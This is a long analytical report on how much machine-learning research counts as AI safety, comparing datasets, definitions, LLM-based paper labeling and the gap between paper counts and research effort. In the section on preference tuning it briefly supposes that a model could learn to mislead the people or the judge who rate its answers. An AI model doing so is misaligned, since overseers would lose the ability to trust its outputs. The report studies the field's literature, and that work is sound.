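The Tracker gives a different account of the early years. Adversarial robustness was its largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. Silva and Oduro count the robustness of narrow vision models as reliability research, so they exclude much of what the Tracker found in those years. The two datasets agree much more closely on later years. Silva and Oduro link the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the spread of chatbots.

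### Preferences and safety in the ACL Anthology

Dönmez and Falenska started their count from alignment rather than safety, selecting 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment from the ACL Anthology. They used a program to find the most distinctive words in each abstract and group the papers into ten clusters by vocabulary. They then combined the clusters into seven framings of alignment.

| Alignment as | Papers | Share |
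|---|---|---|
| Optimizing for preferences | 75 | 26.7% |
| Compatibility with values, morals or cultures | 66 | 23.5% |
| Reducing bias | 45 | 16.0% |
| Safety constraints | 32 | 11.4% |
| Personalization | 25 | 8.9% |
| Working across languages | 21 | 7.5% |
| Factual reliability and consistency | 17 | 6.0% |

The 75 papers on preferences come from two clusters, one on RLHF and reward models (39) and one on preference data and ranking (36). Dönmez and Falenska observe that such papers use preference ratings as a stand-in for social values and rarely say what those values are.

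Most of the 32 papers on safety constraints concern jailbreaks, red-teaming and getting models to refuse harmful requests. The papers use "safety" for anything from governance to bias, so 32 is not a count of catastrophic-risk research. None of the ten clusters is about deception by AI systems or supervising systems more capable than people. This is partly because the survey covers socially desirable behavior, and a paper on catching a model that sabotages its task has no obvious place there.

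Because of their survey's subject, Dönmez and Falenska left out 216 of the 497 papers with an alignment focus, probably including any on making DPO faster. Preference tuning's share of the 497 would be 15% if none of the 216 was about it and 59% if all of them were. The search was also more likely to find papers on preference tuning, because three of its seven keywords were "feedback", "reinforcement" and "preferences".

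### Why none of these is the share of papers using the word

Silva and Oduro, like the Tracker, divide by the number of safety papers. A paper that uses preference tuning only to make a chatbot more useful doesn't count as safety research in either dataset, even if "alignment" is in its title. Silva and Oduro's second stage also removed papers that treated safety as a side note. It dropped 990 of the 3,172 candidates, and nobody has reported how many of those were about preference tuning.

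These missing papers could change the answer a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a conference accepts 300 papers on preference tuning. All of them use "alignment" in the abstract, and 60 have safety as a main goal. The conference also accepts 240 other safety papers, 100 of which use the word. Preference tuning then makes up 60 of the 300 safety papers, or 20%, which is close to alignment training's share in both datasets. But it makes up 300 of the 400 papers that use the word, or 75%.

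Something like this is plausible because many researchers treat alignment and preference tuning as nearly the same thing. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes AI alignment as mainly taking the form of RLHF. Research on other safety topics often doesn't need the word "alignment". For example, a paper on how a small network does arithmetic can count as interpretability, and so as safety research, without mentioning alignment.

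The titles in AAAI's 2026 alignment track are the closest thing to a direct measurement. Of the 40 titles with a form of "align", six (15%) named preference tuning and none named a catastrophic risk. The 15% is probably too low for machine learning as a whole, because titles often don't mention the training method and papers on making preference tuning more efficient could have gone to the main track.

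At the other extreme, Bao and colleagues found that standard methods such as RLHF and DPO made up 82.9% of their total, but that total left out searches for interpretability, oversight and deception.

On this evidence, preference tuning could therefore account for anywhere from about 15% to 60% of papers that use "alignment" in the AI sense, and possibly more. The share is more likely to be in the upper part of that range in the main tracks of machine learning conferences, because they also publish preference tuning work that has nothing to do with safety.

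### Is preference tuning safety research?

People would disagree about how many preference-tuning papers are safety research even if they had a perfect count of them. The argument against including them is that preference tuning mostly improves products. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay by Jessica Dai in the online magazine The Gradient, argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Dai compares reinforcement learning from human feedback to focus groups, which companies were already using long before to find out what people liked.

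Dai argues that preference tuning does little to prevent catastrophe, for two reasons. First, companies choose values that suit a product. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest, and it is easier to average people's views on what those words mean than to deal with serious disagreement or find values that would prevent a disaster. Second, training on preferences changes how a chatbot sounds more than what the underlying model can do. ChatGPT and Claude avoided slurs, for example, but when Dai asked them to describe a female Asian student whose name begins with M, they still produced a stereotype, "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and diligent.

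Two chatbot answers from 2023 are only an illustration, and Dai's argument about incentives concerns two companies, not the university researchers who write many conference papers. Dai also doesn't claim that alignment methods are useless against harm. A method can both help sell a product and make it safer.

Company papers lean toward alignment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared publications on generative AI by companies and universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of 1,272 company papers (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic ones (14%). The companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, with little on what happens after a model is released. This fits Dai's argument, but we would also expect it if companies simply study the models they are training, so it doesn't tell us much about motives.

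RLHF began partly as safety research, with the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and defenders of preference tuning can point to this. But we can't infer from that origin whether a 2025 paper on reducing DPO's memory use contributes to safety.

A better argument is that later safety proposals share components with RLHF. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* lists debate and recursive reward modeling as examples of scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. In recursive reward modeling, people use AI assistants to help them judge the work of a more capable system. Both usually involve training a system on somebody's verdicts, as RLHF does, so they share its weaknesses. If a model can learn to mislead the people who rate its answers, for instance, a debating model could learn to mislead its judge. Research on that weakness is therefore work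 on both preference tuning and a possible route to catastrophe. The argument is much weaker for research that only makes training cheaper.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, warned that companies might use alignment to produce very cautious chatbots, and that annoyed users would come to equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive". Casper quotes this warning and agrees with it in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, but rejects the idea that work on existential risks is separate from work on today's systems. If Casper is right, sorting every paper into either product improvement or catastrophic risk misclassifies papers that do both.

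*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* takes a similar position in practice. It counts iterative alignment as a safety agenda, although its *Methodology* page calls it "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". This description suggests that many people doing the work may not see themselves as pursuing a common safety goal.

The review also gives an idea of what people who follow the field choose to list, and its picture of the field is very different from that in conference proceedings. From more than 3,000 links, including many blog posts, the reviewers kept about 800. These include the 18 outputs on iterative alignment, 22 on control, and 26 on evaluations for deception, scheming and weapons of mass destruction. At the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, papers on alignment training outnumbered those on control by 398 to 2. The review's lists are selections, not full counts, and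 the reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda.

### Risk research that doesn't mention risk

The figures of 1.3% and 4.3% for catastrophic risk may also be too low, because much research on interpretability and oversight aims to prevent catastrophe even if its abstracts describe only a technical result. For example, a tool for reading a powerful system's internal states could help people tell whether it is pursuing its own goals. The Arb Research review lists interpretability as part of technical AI safety, which it defines as work intended to keep future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world.

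Abstracts are a poor guide to such aims. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of safety abstracts mentioned no harm. Only 2% of interpretability abstracts and 5% of those on scalable oversight mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 22% of red-teaming abstracts. The count of harm to people or social groups left out abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk, so the low percentages don't show that these papers ignore it.

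The table shows how the share of catastrophic-risk research changes as more topics count toward it. Each row includes the topics in the rows above.

| Topics counted as catastrophic-risk research | Silva and Oduro | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, biorisk | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Scalable oversight | 6.5% | 11.4% |
| Monitoring, model organisms, agent foundations | 9.1% | 15.0% |
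| Interpretability | 44.0% | 43.3% |

The first row is too strict, since scalable oversight is meant to supervise systems whose work people can't check. The last row is too generous because Silva and Oduro count any interpretability research that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it uses toy models. People could do such research purely out of curiosity.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 post by a newcomer to the field, takes a harsher view of the literature. The author started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. The database now holds almost 4,000 papers. The author believes that most papers are written to build an academic reputation, not to make catastrophe less likely, and that interpretability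 in particular offers endless interesting projects. This is an impression, not a measurement, and a paper written to advance a career can still be useful. But it suggests that counting all interpretability work as catastrophic-risk research would credit many researchers with a purpose they may not have.

A reasonable range for catastrophic-risk research is therefore about 5% to 15% of safety papers, plus an unknown part of interpretability and red-teaming.

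### A count that would settle the split

To do the missing study, a researcher would collect every abstract from the main machine learning conferences that contains a form of "align", remove those that use the word in other senses, and draw a random sample from the rest. Readers would need to answer two separate questions about each sampled paper: whether it is about training from preferences, and what failure it is meant to prevent.

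| | Catastrophic failure | Another harm | No harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | A reward model that a more capable system can't mislead | Using DPO to stop a medical chatbot from giving dangerous advice | A version of DPO that needs less memory |
| Other work | Detecting sabotage by an AI agent | Measuring racial bias in a hiring tool | Mapping the concepts inside a small language model |

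A single list of topics would probably put the first paper under either alignment training or scalable oversight, and either label would leave out half of the paper's subject.

Anyone classifying the papers would need to read the introductions as well as the abstracts. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), for example, mentions its safety motive in the introduction but not in the abstract.

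With a random sample of 1,000 papers, the sampling error would be about three percentage points either way for a 30% share and a little over one point for a 4% share. With 100 papers, a 4% share would be almost impossible to tell from a 1% or 8% share.

*The Guardrail*, a website that collects safety research, already does part of this. It uses Gemini 3 Flash to sort papers into ten areas, including RLHF, AI control and alignment theory, and has processed the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. But it first removes papers that the model classifies as irrelevant to AI safety, so, like the other two datasets, it would leave out papers concerned with usefulness but not safety. Its areas also describe a paper's topic, not its purpose.

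A language model could probably answer the question about preferences, since the methods have distinctive names. The question about purpose is harder. The Tracker's developers considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that language models judged this poorly and that even people sometimes disagreed. To judge purpose, at least two people would have to read each paper, and the researcher would have to publish how often they disagreed.

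## How the definition of the field changes the count

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from many of the same conferences into safety and ethics. By matching titles within each conference and year, they found 4,317 papers with labels in both studies. The two sets of labels differ on most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research.

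### Two labels for the same papers

| Silva and Oduro's class | 1,882 papers earlier labeled safety | 344 earlier labeled explainability | 2,091 earlier labeled ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 19.2% | 4.7% |
| Reliability | 31.0% | 44.5% | 4.5% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 18.0% | 9.6% |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 18.3% | 81.1% |

The studies agree on about four in five ethics papers but only about one in four safety papers. Agreement on safety would probably be lower if the comparison used Silva and Oduro's final labels instead of those from their more inclusive first stage.

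Much of the disagreement is about robustness, uncertainty and explainability. Roytburg and Miller asked their language model whether a paper was mainly about making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved, and they listed robustness and interpretability as examples. Silva and Oduro have a separate class for reliability and explanation in narrow or already deployed systems. A paper on an image classifier that warns its user when an image shows an unfamiliar animal therefore counts as safety research for Roytburg and Miller, but as reliability research for Silva and Oduro. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that safety researchers also claim this work, but they keep it separate so that ordinary improvements in reliability don't count as progress on safety.

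That boundary accounts for 583 of the 1,368 disagreements about safety papers. The later study put another 604 of the disputed papers in general machine learning. Silva and Oduro explain that these use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system avoids actions it has little evidence about. But whether these are safety papers also depends partly on the definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without doing damage, as one of its five problems, so a reader who started from that paper might well count some of the 604 as safety papers.

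The two studies' overall percentages are similar despite these differences. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, or 2.8% of their collection. Silva and Oduro confirmed 2,182 safety papers, or 3.1% of theirs.

The totals can be so close because the narrower study also found papers that the broader one missed. Only about 680 of Silva and Oduro's 3,172 candidate safety papers are among the matched papers. Of the rest, 700 might be 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which the earlier study didn't include, and at most 1,129 could be papers whose titles failed to match. That leaves at least 650 or so that the earlier keyword search probably never returned.

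### Growth that comes from the definition

Silva and Oduro count an attack on a narrow vision model as reliability research and an attack on a language model as safety research. In an invented example, researchers publish 100 papers on attacks in each of two years. If some of them attack image classifiers in the first year and chatbots in the second, the number of safety papers rises even though nobody has taken up a new line of work.

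| Year | Attacks on image classifiers | Attacks on language models | Safety papers, if all attacks count | Safety papers, if only attacks on language models count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2025 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 70 |

The narrower definition produces sevenfold growth and the broader one produces none.

The rule is still defensible. Fooling an image classifier produces a wrong label, but fooling a language model that can access a company's files might give the attacker those files. Silva and Oduro chose their definition because it resembles the one in AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that require a company to act. By that standard, researchers who switch from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models have moved into safety research. But the higher count doesn't show that more people are studying attacks.

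Silva and Oduro divide privacy research in a similar way. They classify methods for training a model without exposing personal data as ethics, and attacks that extract training data from a language model as safety.

The rule about attacks can't explain all of the growth. It doesn't apply to papers on interpretability and monitoring, whose share of all papers in Silva and Oduro's data rose about 7.6-fold from 2020 to 2025, compared with 13-fold for safety as a whole. Some of that rise may still come from the definition, which counts research on how a model represents things as safety but usually counts research explaining a finished model's individual decisions as reliability. A shift from the second kind of research to the first would also raise the safety count.

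The count also depends on how strictly a study applies its definition. In their second stage, Silva and Oduro dropped papers that treated safety as a side note. In the counts after this stage, safety's share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. In the counts before it, the share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. They conclude from the similar shape of the two curves that the trend is not an artifact of their first stage. The rise in percentage points is about the same in both counts, but the multiple is much smaller before the second stage. Adding 1.5 points to both ends gives a rise from 2.0% to 7.9%, which is fourfold instead of 13-fold.

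### Georgetown's worldwide estimate

The broadest count comes from ETO, a project at Georgetown University's CSET. ETO defines AI safety research as research on getting AI systems to do their job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, bias, monitoring, testing, and user training. ETO would count both a paper on a credit-scoring program that discriminates by race and a paper on a self-driving car that can't see well in fog. Silva and Oduro would normally put the first under ethics and the second under reliability.

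ETO ordinarily leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and research agendas. Excluding research agendas seems to rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. ETO also leaves out indirect effects, such as how widespread use of AI might destabilize governments.

To apply the definition at scale, CSET staff first labeled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules for recognizing safety research, kept the rules with at least 74% precision, and used them to label a much larger set. Finally, it trained a classifier on those rule-generated labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in CSET's corpus. The corpus holds more than 260 million publications from six databases (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*).

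Most of the rules presumably looked for keywords, but ETO mentions publication year as another clue it considered. A rule that treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety would build some growth into the training labels. ETO doesn't say in its description of the definition whether it kept such a rule, or how much the rule affected the final classifier.

ETO has published three rounds of figures. Growth here means the change in yearly output from the first year of the period to the last, so growth of 312% is roughly a fourfold increase.

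| Period | Safety articles | Growth | Share of AI research | With American authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% | not compared here |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | no worldwide figure | about 3% | 21% |

The first row is from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and the second from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which notes an especially big jump in 2023. The totals in the third row are estimates from other figures. ETO lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3%.

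The share may have risen from 2% to 3%, but these figures can't establish it because ETO's data changed between the last two rounds. In the second round, 30% of 45,000 articles had American authors, or about 13,500. In the third, only 11,829 did, although the period had moved forward a year and the field was growing. American researchers almost certainly didn't publish less. ETO says it had improved its information on authors' affiliations and its classification of research fields. The earlier shares were also rounded.

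### Why one count gives 2% and another 6%

The AI Safety Research Tracker puts safety at 6.1% of papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2025, and Silva and Oduro put it at 6.4% across their ten conferences. Judging by *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the Tracker's four classes are nearly identical to Silva and Oduro's, and both projects used models from the DeepSeek family. The two projects would probably make many of the same choices about borderline papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

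ETO's definition is much broader than the Tracker's, yet its share is less than half as large. Much of the gap arises because ETO's figures cover six years at a time, most of them before the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025. Pooling the Tracker's papers from 2019 to 2024 gives 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, which is below ETO's share for the same years.

Broadening the definition more than doubles the share of papers counted at the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller included 2,046 of 33,985 papers from NeurIPS and ICML up to 2024 and ICLR up to 2025, or 6.0%. Their count combines safety and ethics, so it is fairly close to ETO's definition, which also covers bias and governance. Under the Tracker's narrower definition, the share at these conferences is about 2.5%.

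The choice of venue has an effect of similar size. With a broad definition in both cases, the share is 6.0% at the leading conferences and just under 3% in AI research worldwide.

| Definition | Leading machine learning conferences | AI research worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | about 2.5% | not measured, perhaps 1% |
| Broad | about 6% | just under 3% |

The 1% figure is based on the assumption that the narrow share, like the broad one, is half as large worldwide as at the conferences. The other figures are approximate too. Roytburg and Miller's keywords missed relevant papers, which makes the 6% figure too low, but their count also included privacy research that ETO mostly excludes.

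A likely reason for the effect of venue is the large amount of applied work in worldwide AI research. Articles about detecting tumors in scans, for example, add to the total but are rarely about safety. The total also depends on whether researchers count those articles as AI research or as medicine. In a 2023 report, CSET found that the method for identifying AI publications affects the results of studies that use them.

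### Counting a phrase and reviewing a literature

Searching for the name of the field gives a far smaller count. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and analyzed 608 publications dating from 1995 to June 2025. Only 266 of them appeared between 2018 and 2023. ETO counted about 45,000 articles for the same period, about 170 times as many.

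The growth rates are nonetheless close. Azmi and colleagues' count rose 353%, from 19 publications in 2018 to 86 in 2023, while ETO's rose 312%. This could easily be a coincidence, because the first count measures the popularity of a name and the second measures activity in a broad area of engineering. Azmi and colleagues also describe their 608 publications as the most cited, so they may have left out some recent ones that had not had time to collect citations.

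Most safety papers evidently don't use the phrase. In 2024, Azmi and colleagues found 198 publications in all of Scopus, while the Tracker found 370 at three conferences. Azmi and colleagues' whole collection includes only 17 papers from the NeurIPS proceedings.

The definition also changes which countries seem to lead. The table shows, for each country, the percentage of publications with at least one author from there.

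| Country | ETO, 2019–2024 | Azmi and colleagues, 1995–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 37% |
| China | 12% | 8% |
| Germany | 5% | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 19% |
| India | 4% | 4% |

The United Kingdom's share is more than four times as large in the phrase search. Researchers there may be more likely to describe their work as AI safety, while others do similar work under names such as robustness. Missing information about authors in ETO's data could also explain some of the gap.

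In a small collection, one person can change the ranking of institutions. The University of Louisville and Oxford are tied for first place in Azmi and colleagues' list, with 25 publications each. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, wrote or co-wrote 25 publications in the collection, so his work probably accounts for the university's position. In ETO's figures, Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles and Tsinghua University is second with 588.

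*AI Safety for Everyone*, a review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, falls between these extremes. After a broad search, they kept only 383 papers for close reading, all of which gave the need for safe AI as a motive. The subjects of these papers are more informative than their number, which is a poor measure of the field's size.

They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group concerns noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data or corrupted images. Many papers in the collection deal with older methods such as support vector machines and random forests. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", includes research on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, most of the largest group would count as reliability or general machine learning, while the corrigibility papers would remain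 in safety.

Each definition suits its authors' purpose. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering, and that equating it with existential risk excludes people who work on safety for other reasons. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whose harm counts under the definition that companies use, so a broader definition would not have answered their question. A broad count is better for estimating how much research could make AI products more dependable. The narrow count is better for estimating how much research deals with dangers from highly capable systems, though it still includes many papers whose authors had no such danger in mind.

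### How reliable a language model's labels are

Different readers may apply the same definition differently. Silva and Oduro tested their labels by having a second language model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, follow the same instructions on samples of the papers. At the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. At the second stage, where a model had to decide whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, they agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46.

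Kappa is so much lower at the second stage because the models would often have agreed by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

With p = 0.85 and kappa = 0.46, c is about 0.72. Two models that labeled papers at random, each keeping its usual fraction, would agree on about 72% of them. The real models improved on that by 13 percentage points out of a possible 28, and 13/28 is about 0.46.

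Chance agreement is high because both models kept most papers. DeepSeek, which produced the study's labels, kept 77% at this stage. Chance agreement was 72%, so Gemma must have kept about 91% (0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09 ≈ 0.72). These rates and the 85% agreement are enough to reconstruct how the two models sorted a typical 100 papers.

| | Gemma keeps | Gemma drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek keeps | 76.5 | 0.5 | 77 |
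| DeepSeek drops | 14.5 | 8.5 | 23 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The models differ mainly in how strict they are. Nearly all the disagreements are over papers that DeepSeek dropped and Gemma would have kept. Gemma dropped only eight or nine of the 23 papers that DeepSeek dropped. If the difference is the same for safety papers as for the whole sample, which also includes ethics papers, Gemma would have confirmed nearly 2,600 safety papers instead of 2,182.

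Silva and Oduro point out that kappa falls sharply when one label dominates, so they also report Gwet's AC1. It estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average fraction kept, here about 0.84. This puts chance agreement at 27% instead of 72% and gives an AC1 of 0.79. Both values are valid, but agreement on the easy majority raises AC1 much more than kappa. Because this stage is meant to remove papers, the low agreement on which ones to remove matters more.

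The two models also agreed on a paper's broad topic group 85% of the time, but here kappa was high, at 0.83, because with many groups to choose from they would agree by chance only about 12% of the time. The sorting of safety and ethics papers into topics is therefore more reliable than the decision about which papers belong in the study.

One of the two researchers read the papers on which the models disagreed. At the second stage, the researcher sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the stricter count. However, the researcher was applying their own study's definition and did not review papers that both models mislabeled. Silva and Oduro also ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the output vary from run to run. They don't report how often DeepSeek gives a paper the same label when run twice.

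Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two people who checked 120 of their language model's decisions. This figure is almost certainly raw agreement, because they also mention 111 examples, and 111/120 is exactly 0.925. If the two people accepted papers at about the rate the language model did at those venues, roughly 59%, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa would be about 0.84, which is still high.

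The two people who checked Roytburg and Miller's labels agreed with the language model on 91% and 94% of papers. That agreement shows only that the people and the model applied the same instructions consistently. Silva and Oduro's model, which followed different instructions, put barely a quarter of the matched safety papers in its own safety class. Running one model on all 4,317 papers with both sets of instructions would show how much of this difference comes from the definitions and how much from the models.

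## What paper counts miss about research effort

Even if every paper were labeled correctly, a count of safety papers would measure publications rather than research effort. Research effort is the people, time, money and computing power spent on a problem, whether or not anybody publishes the results. The number of papers a given amount of effort produces depends on several factors, so the count can change while effort stays the same.

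### From effort to a count

If effort means working time, then

papers counted = person-years × fraction spent on work that gets published × papers per person-year of that work × fraction of those papers at the venues searched × fraction that the count recognizes

A person-year is one person working full time for a year. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
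| Person-years of alignment research | 100 | 100 |
| Fraction spent on work that gets published | 60% | 60% |
| Papers per person-year of that work | 1 | 1.25 |
| Papers published anywhere | 60 | 75 |
| Fraction at the conferences searched | 50% | 60% |
| Conference papers | 30 | 45 |
| Fraction that the count recognizes as alignment | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Papers counted | 20 | 40 |

The count doubles because of three modest changes, although the same 100 people work the same hours. They write 25% more papers, send a slightly larger fraction of them to conferences, and more often use the keywords being counted. Conversely, if a company hires another 100 researchers and publishes none of their work, effort doubles but the count stays at 20.

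If effort is measured in money, the number of papers also depends on how much each one costs. A budget of $2 million pays for 10 papers at $200,000 each or 20 at $100,000 each. The cost falls when researchers can download a model instead of training one, and rises when an experiment needs a very large model. A student's project on a single graphics card and a year's work by a team of 30 each count as one paper.

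### What companies publish and what they keep

Conference proceedings include only part of the safety research that companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* examined generative AI research by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including work from outside conferences. It found 383 safety and reliability papers from the companies and 795 from the universities. The researchers also divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI employees among its four authors counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduced the totals to 255 for the companies and 438 for the universities.

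By that measure, safety made up about 17% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. A table in the study seems to put these shares at 20% and 14%, but its row for all generative AI papers evidently leaves out the safety papers, since adding them back gives the totals reported elsewhere.

Even this broader search missed important work. The main database, OpenAlex, held no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications from the companies' websites, but they didn't do the same for Meta. The InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations, was apparently missing, and the data included only OpenAI's announcement of the model.

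The researchers deliberately left out system cards, the reports in which companies describe a new model's abilities, its risks, and the tests they ran on it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can occupy a whole team for weeks, but if the results appear only in a system card, that work adds nothing to a count of conference papers.

Companies also do research they never publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that public research on generative AI declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. It cites a report that the company might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, and notes that the company had also taken on product work for the Gemini models. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, and universities have much less reason to keep results secret. The number of conference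 papers on language models was growing quickly, so part of the decline may come from the database's delay in recording new papers. The figures also cover all generative AI research, so they are weak evidence about safety research in particular.

The researchers also looked for papers on eight high-risk subjects, including medicine, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive behavior. These made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. On misinformation, they found eight company papers and 53 university papers. They conclude that companies neglect the risks of products already in use.

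That conclusion may be right, but a lack of papers is poor evidence for it. The researchers explain that companies have user logs and incident reports that outsiders can't see, and that publishing what these contain could expose the companies to lawsuits. A company might therefore study its product closely and keep the findings to itself. We can't tell from a paper count whether it did that or didn't study the product at all.

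Paper counts also miss large differences in influence. The five companies wrote 30% of the generative AI papers in the study but received 60% of the citations. OpenAI's 64 papers had more citations than Carnegie Mellon's 878, even excluding the InstructGPT paper, yet a paper count gives Carnegie Mellon almost 14 times OpenAI's weight. Citations don't measure effort either, because a famous product draws attention to the papers behind it.

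### Who is behind the growth at conferences

The AI Safety Research Tracker checked which safety papers had a connection to a known safety organization, training program or funder. It searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list, then used a language model to verify the matches. Five of the nine safety papers had such a connection in 2019, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose full text it could retrieve in 2026.

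Connected papers thus grew 30-fold, while the others grew about 200-fold, from four to 804, and accounted for about 85% of the total increase. The starting total of nine papers is very small, but the decline in the connected share doesn't depend on it. The developers found about 600 connected papers over the whole period, roughly a third of the safety papers from before 2026.

This is good evidence that most of the growth in conference papers came from outside the listed organizations. Those organizations' own output rose, so the growth elsewhere doesn't mean they reduced their efforts. It also doesn't mean that hundreds of researchers switched to safety, because some may have done similar work for years before describing it in terms a classifier recognizes.

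The 16% is also a minimum, because the search misses organizations that aren't on the list and mentors whom authors thank only deep in an appendix. If new organizations have appeared faster than the developers could add them to the list, part of the decline is artificial.

The ranking of organizations depends on what counts as involvement. Google DeepMind's employees appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. If only the lead organization is counted, MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, ranks first with 48 papers. Authors credit Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, in 120 papers, twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder. These acknowledgments don't show how much money each paper received.

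### Headcount and funding

The number of people working on safety has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. According to a tally from September 2025, organizations focused on technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent staff, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on subjects such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. Over the same three years, the number of safety papers in the Tracker grew 15.5-fold.

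Most of those papers came from people outside these organizations, so technical staff didn't become eight times as productive. Staff numbers are better compared with papers connected to a safety organization or funder. In 2022 there were only 48 safety papers in total, so at most 48 had such a connection. In 2026 at least 150 did, with NeurIPS not yet counted, so the number at least tripled. If a third of the 2022 papers had a connection, the number grew about ninefold. According to the tally, technical staff grew by 21% a year, slightly more than doubling in four years. The two lists of organizations differ, but papers probably grew faster than staff even among safety specialists.

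The staff numbers are rough. The person who made the tally found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. The tally lists ten people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It includes Apart Research twice, once with ten people and once with 40. It also leaves out many Chinese groups and most academics who study safety outside safety organizations. If the number of such academics has grown as fast as the Tracker's data suggest, the true headcount has more than doubled.

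Training programs are adding people quickly. By one forecast, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. If the average fellowship lasted three months, the fellows would contribute 500 to 625 person-years, about as much as all the technical staff in the 2025 tally. A beginner's three-month project and several years of work by an experienced team can each produce one conference paper.

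Funding is harder to compare with papers. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up almost 60% from around 36 in June 2025. The available donation figures are too broad to show how much money reached independent researchers. The extra papers could have come from more money, cheaper research or a change in what university groups chose to study.

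In other countries, much of the money comes from people whose wealth depends on AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, points to employees of leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation, and suspects that other major donors are also heavily exposed to AI. Donations could therefore rise or fall with the value of AI companies long before the number of papers changed. Calculating the average cost of a safety paper would require a full estimate of spending, which would also have to include what companies pay their safety researchers, the computing power those researchers use, and the ordinary university salaries behind most conference papers.

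### AI tools and the number of papers per person

AI tools let people produce more papers without working longer. ArXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes on arXiv's behalf that advanced AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. She also reports a sharp rise in submissions per author across open-access repositories, and a paper count alone can't show whether that rise took more effort.

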